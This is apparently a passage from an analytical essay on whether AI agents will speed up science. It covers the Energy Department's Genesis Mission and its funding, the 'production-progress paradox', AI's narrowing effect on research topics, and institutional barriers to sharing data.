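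*Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reported on 3 December that the department was already deploying agents across its national laboratories and working towards a broader network. This is evidence that the laboratories have access to agents, and perhaps use them regularly, but it does not show whether agents have changed the pace of research. Other parts of the plan are further off. According to Lab Manager, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a four-year, $10 million project to build an open-source system in which agents plan and carry out materials research.

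Gil describes limited funding as the main obstacle and says it keeps the mission from having as much impact as it should. He made these comments to Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee has proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for work related to the mission. Gil is lobbying for funds, so he has an incentive to emphasize funding. But he also said that making old datasets usable by AI still requires a "huge amount of effort", which is a shortage of deployment capacity.

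Spending on AI can also compete with the research it is supposed to speed up. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. If an agency closed a scientific instrument to pay for AI agents, it would lose the means of testing the ideas they produced.

The mission's target will be hard to check because nobody agrees how to measure scientific productivity. Doubling it in ten years would take growth of about 7.2% a year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues divided American economic growth by the effective number of researchers and found that research productivity had been falling by about 5% a year. If that trend continued, productivity on their measure would fall by 40% in a decade, so doubling it would require AI to make research about 3.3 times as productive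 as it would otherwise be.

### More papers without more progress

Some critics think that rapid adoption could slow science. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue in *Could AI slow science?* that progress stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. Universities reward scientists for publishing, and AI makes papers easier to produce. Reviewers and readers have no more time than before, so good work becomes harder to find.

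They also worry about errors and shallow understanding. Scientists who adopt AI without knowing its pitfalls can let test data slip into the training data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. A model can also predict well without explaining anything. Astronomers who believed that the Sun circled the Earth made quite accurate predictions for centuries by adding circles to their theory, and AI could similarly help scientists prolong a wrong theory.

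*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) analysed about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But the range of topics covered by research that used AI was about 5% narrower. Ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner, so AI may not have caused all of the difference in output. Most of the papers also predate today's agents.

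The paradox is open to doubt. Progress may have slowed because the easy discoveries came first, in which case the extra papers are a result of the slowdown, not its cause. The measures of progress are also disputed. Critics attribute one well-known finding, that papers have become less disruptive, to a data error, and Kapoor and Narayanan treat it as preliminary. They also concede in *Could AI slow science?* that their prediction may not hold in every field. Mathematics looks like an exception so far, because computers can check proofs even when many are published. Their argument is more convincing in fields where a weak result can go unchallenged for years. In those fields, deploying AI faster would do little good unless universities also changed what they reward.

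### Human judgment and shared data

Two other views put the limit in scientists and their institutions. Agrawal and colleagues model research in four stages. AI is strongest where it can search a huge number of combinations using plenty of data, and their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But they assume that human judgment will remain essential at some stages for about ten years. In their model, science therefore gains more from better AI when a larger share of scientists know how to use it, which makes training a form of deployment capacity. A chemist on the SLAC battery project said that the team's members are not all experts in AI and depend on colleagues who are.

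The assumption that scientists must supply the judgment already looks doubtful in theoretical computer science, where a model found the core of a major algorithm by itself. It has held up better elsewhere, as agents' work fell far short of a human paper in Epoch AI's test and people still choose the experiments at SLAC. If models acquire good judgment in the laboratory too, training scientists to use AI will matter less, and the capacity to run experiments will matter more.

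Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, argue that the main barriers are social and institutional. Universities give little credit for the dull work of preparing data, so researchers leave it in incompatible formats. In one case from cancer research, people spent 329.5 hours over six months reconciling nine data files and found only 41 fields that appeared in three or more of them. Many scientists also lack computing power. In a *Nature* survey, only 10% had access to state-of-the-art hardware.

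Agents might now do much of that data work far faster. If so, better models would remove a barrier that Channing and Ghosh call social. In 2025 they also doubted that AI systems could do science by themselves, and the mathematical results of 2026 have weakened that objection. But an agent cannot reconcile files that a laboratory refuses to share, or reconstruct a measurement that nobody labelled. Scientists will keep withholding data as long as sharing it helps their rivals more than their own careers, and funders can change that by making data sharing a condition of their grants.
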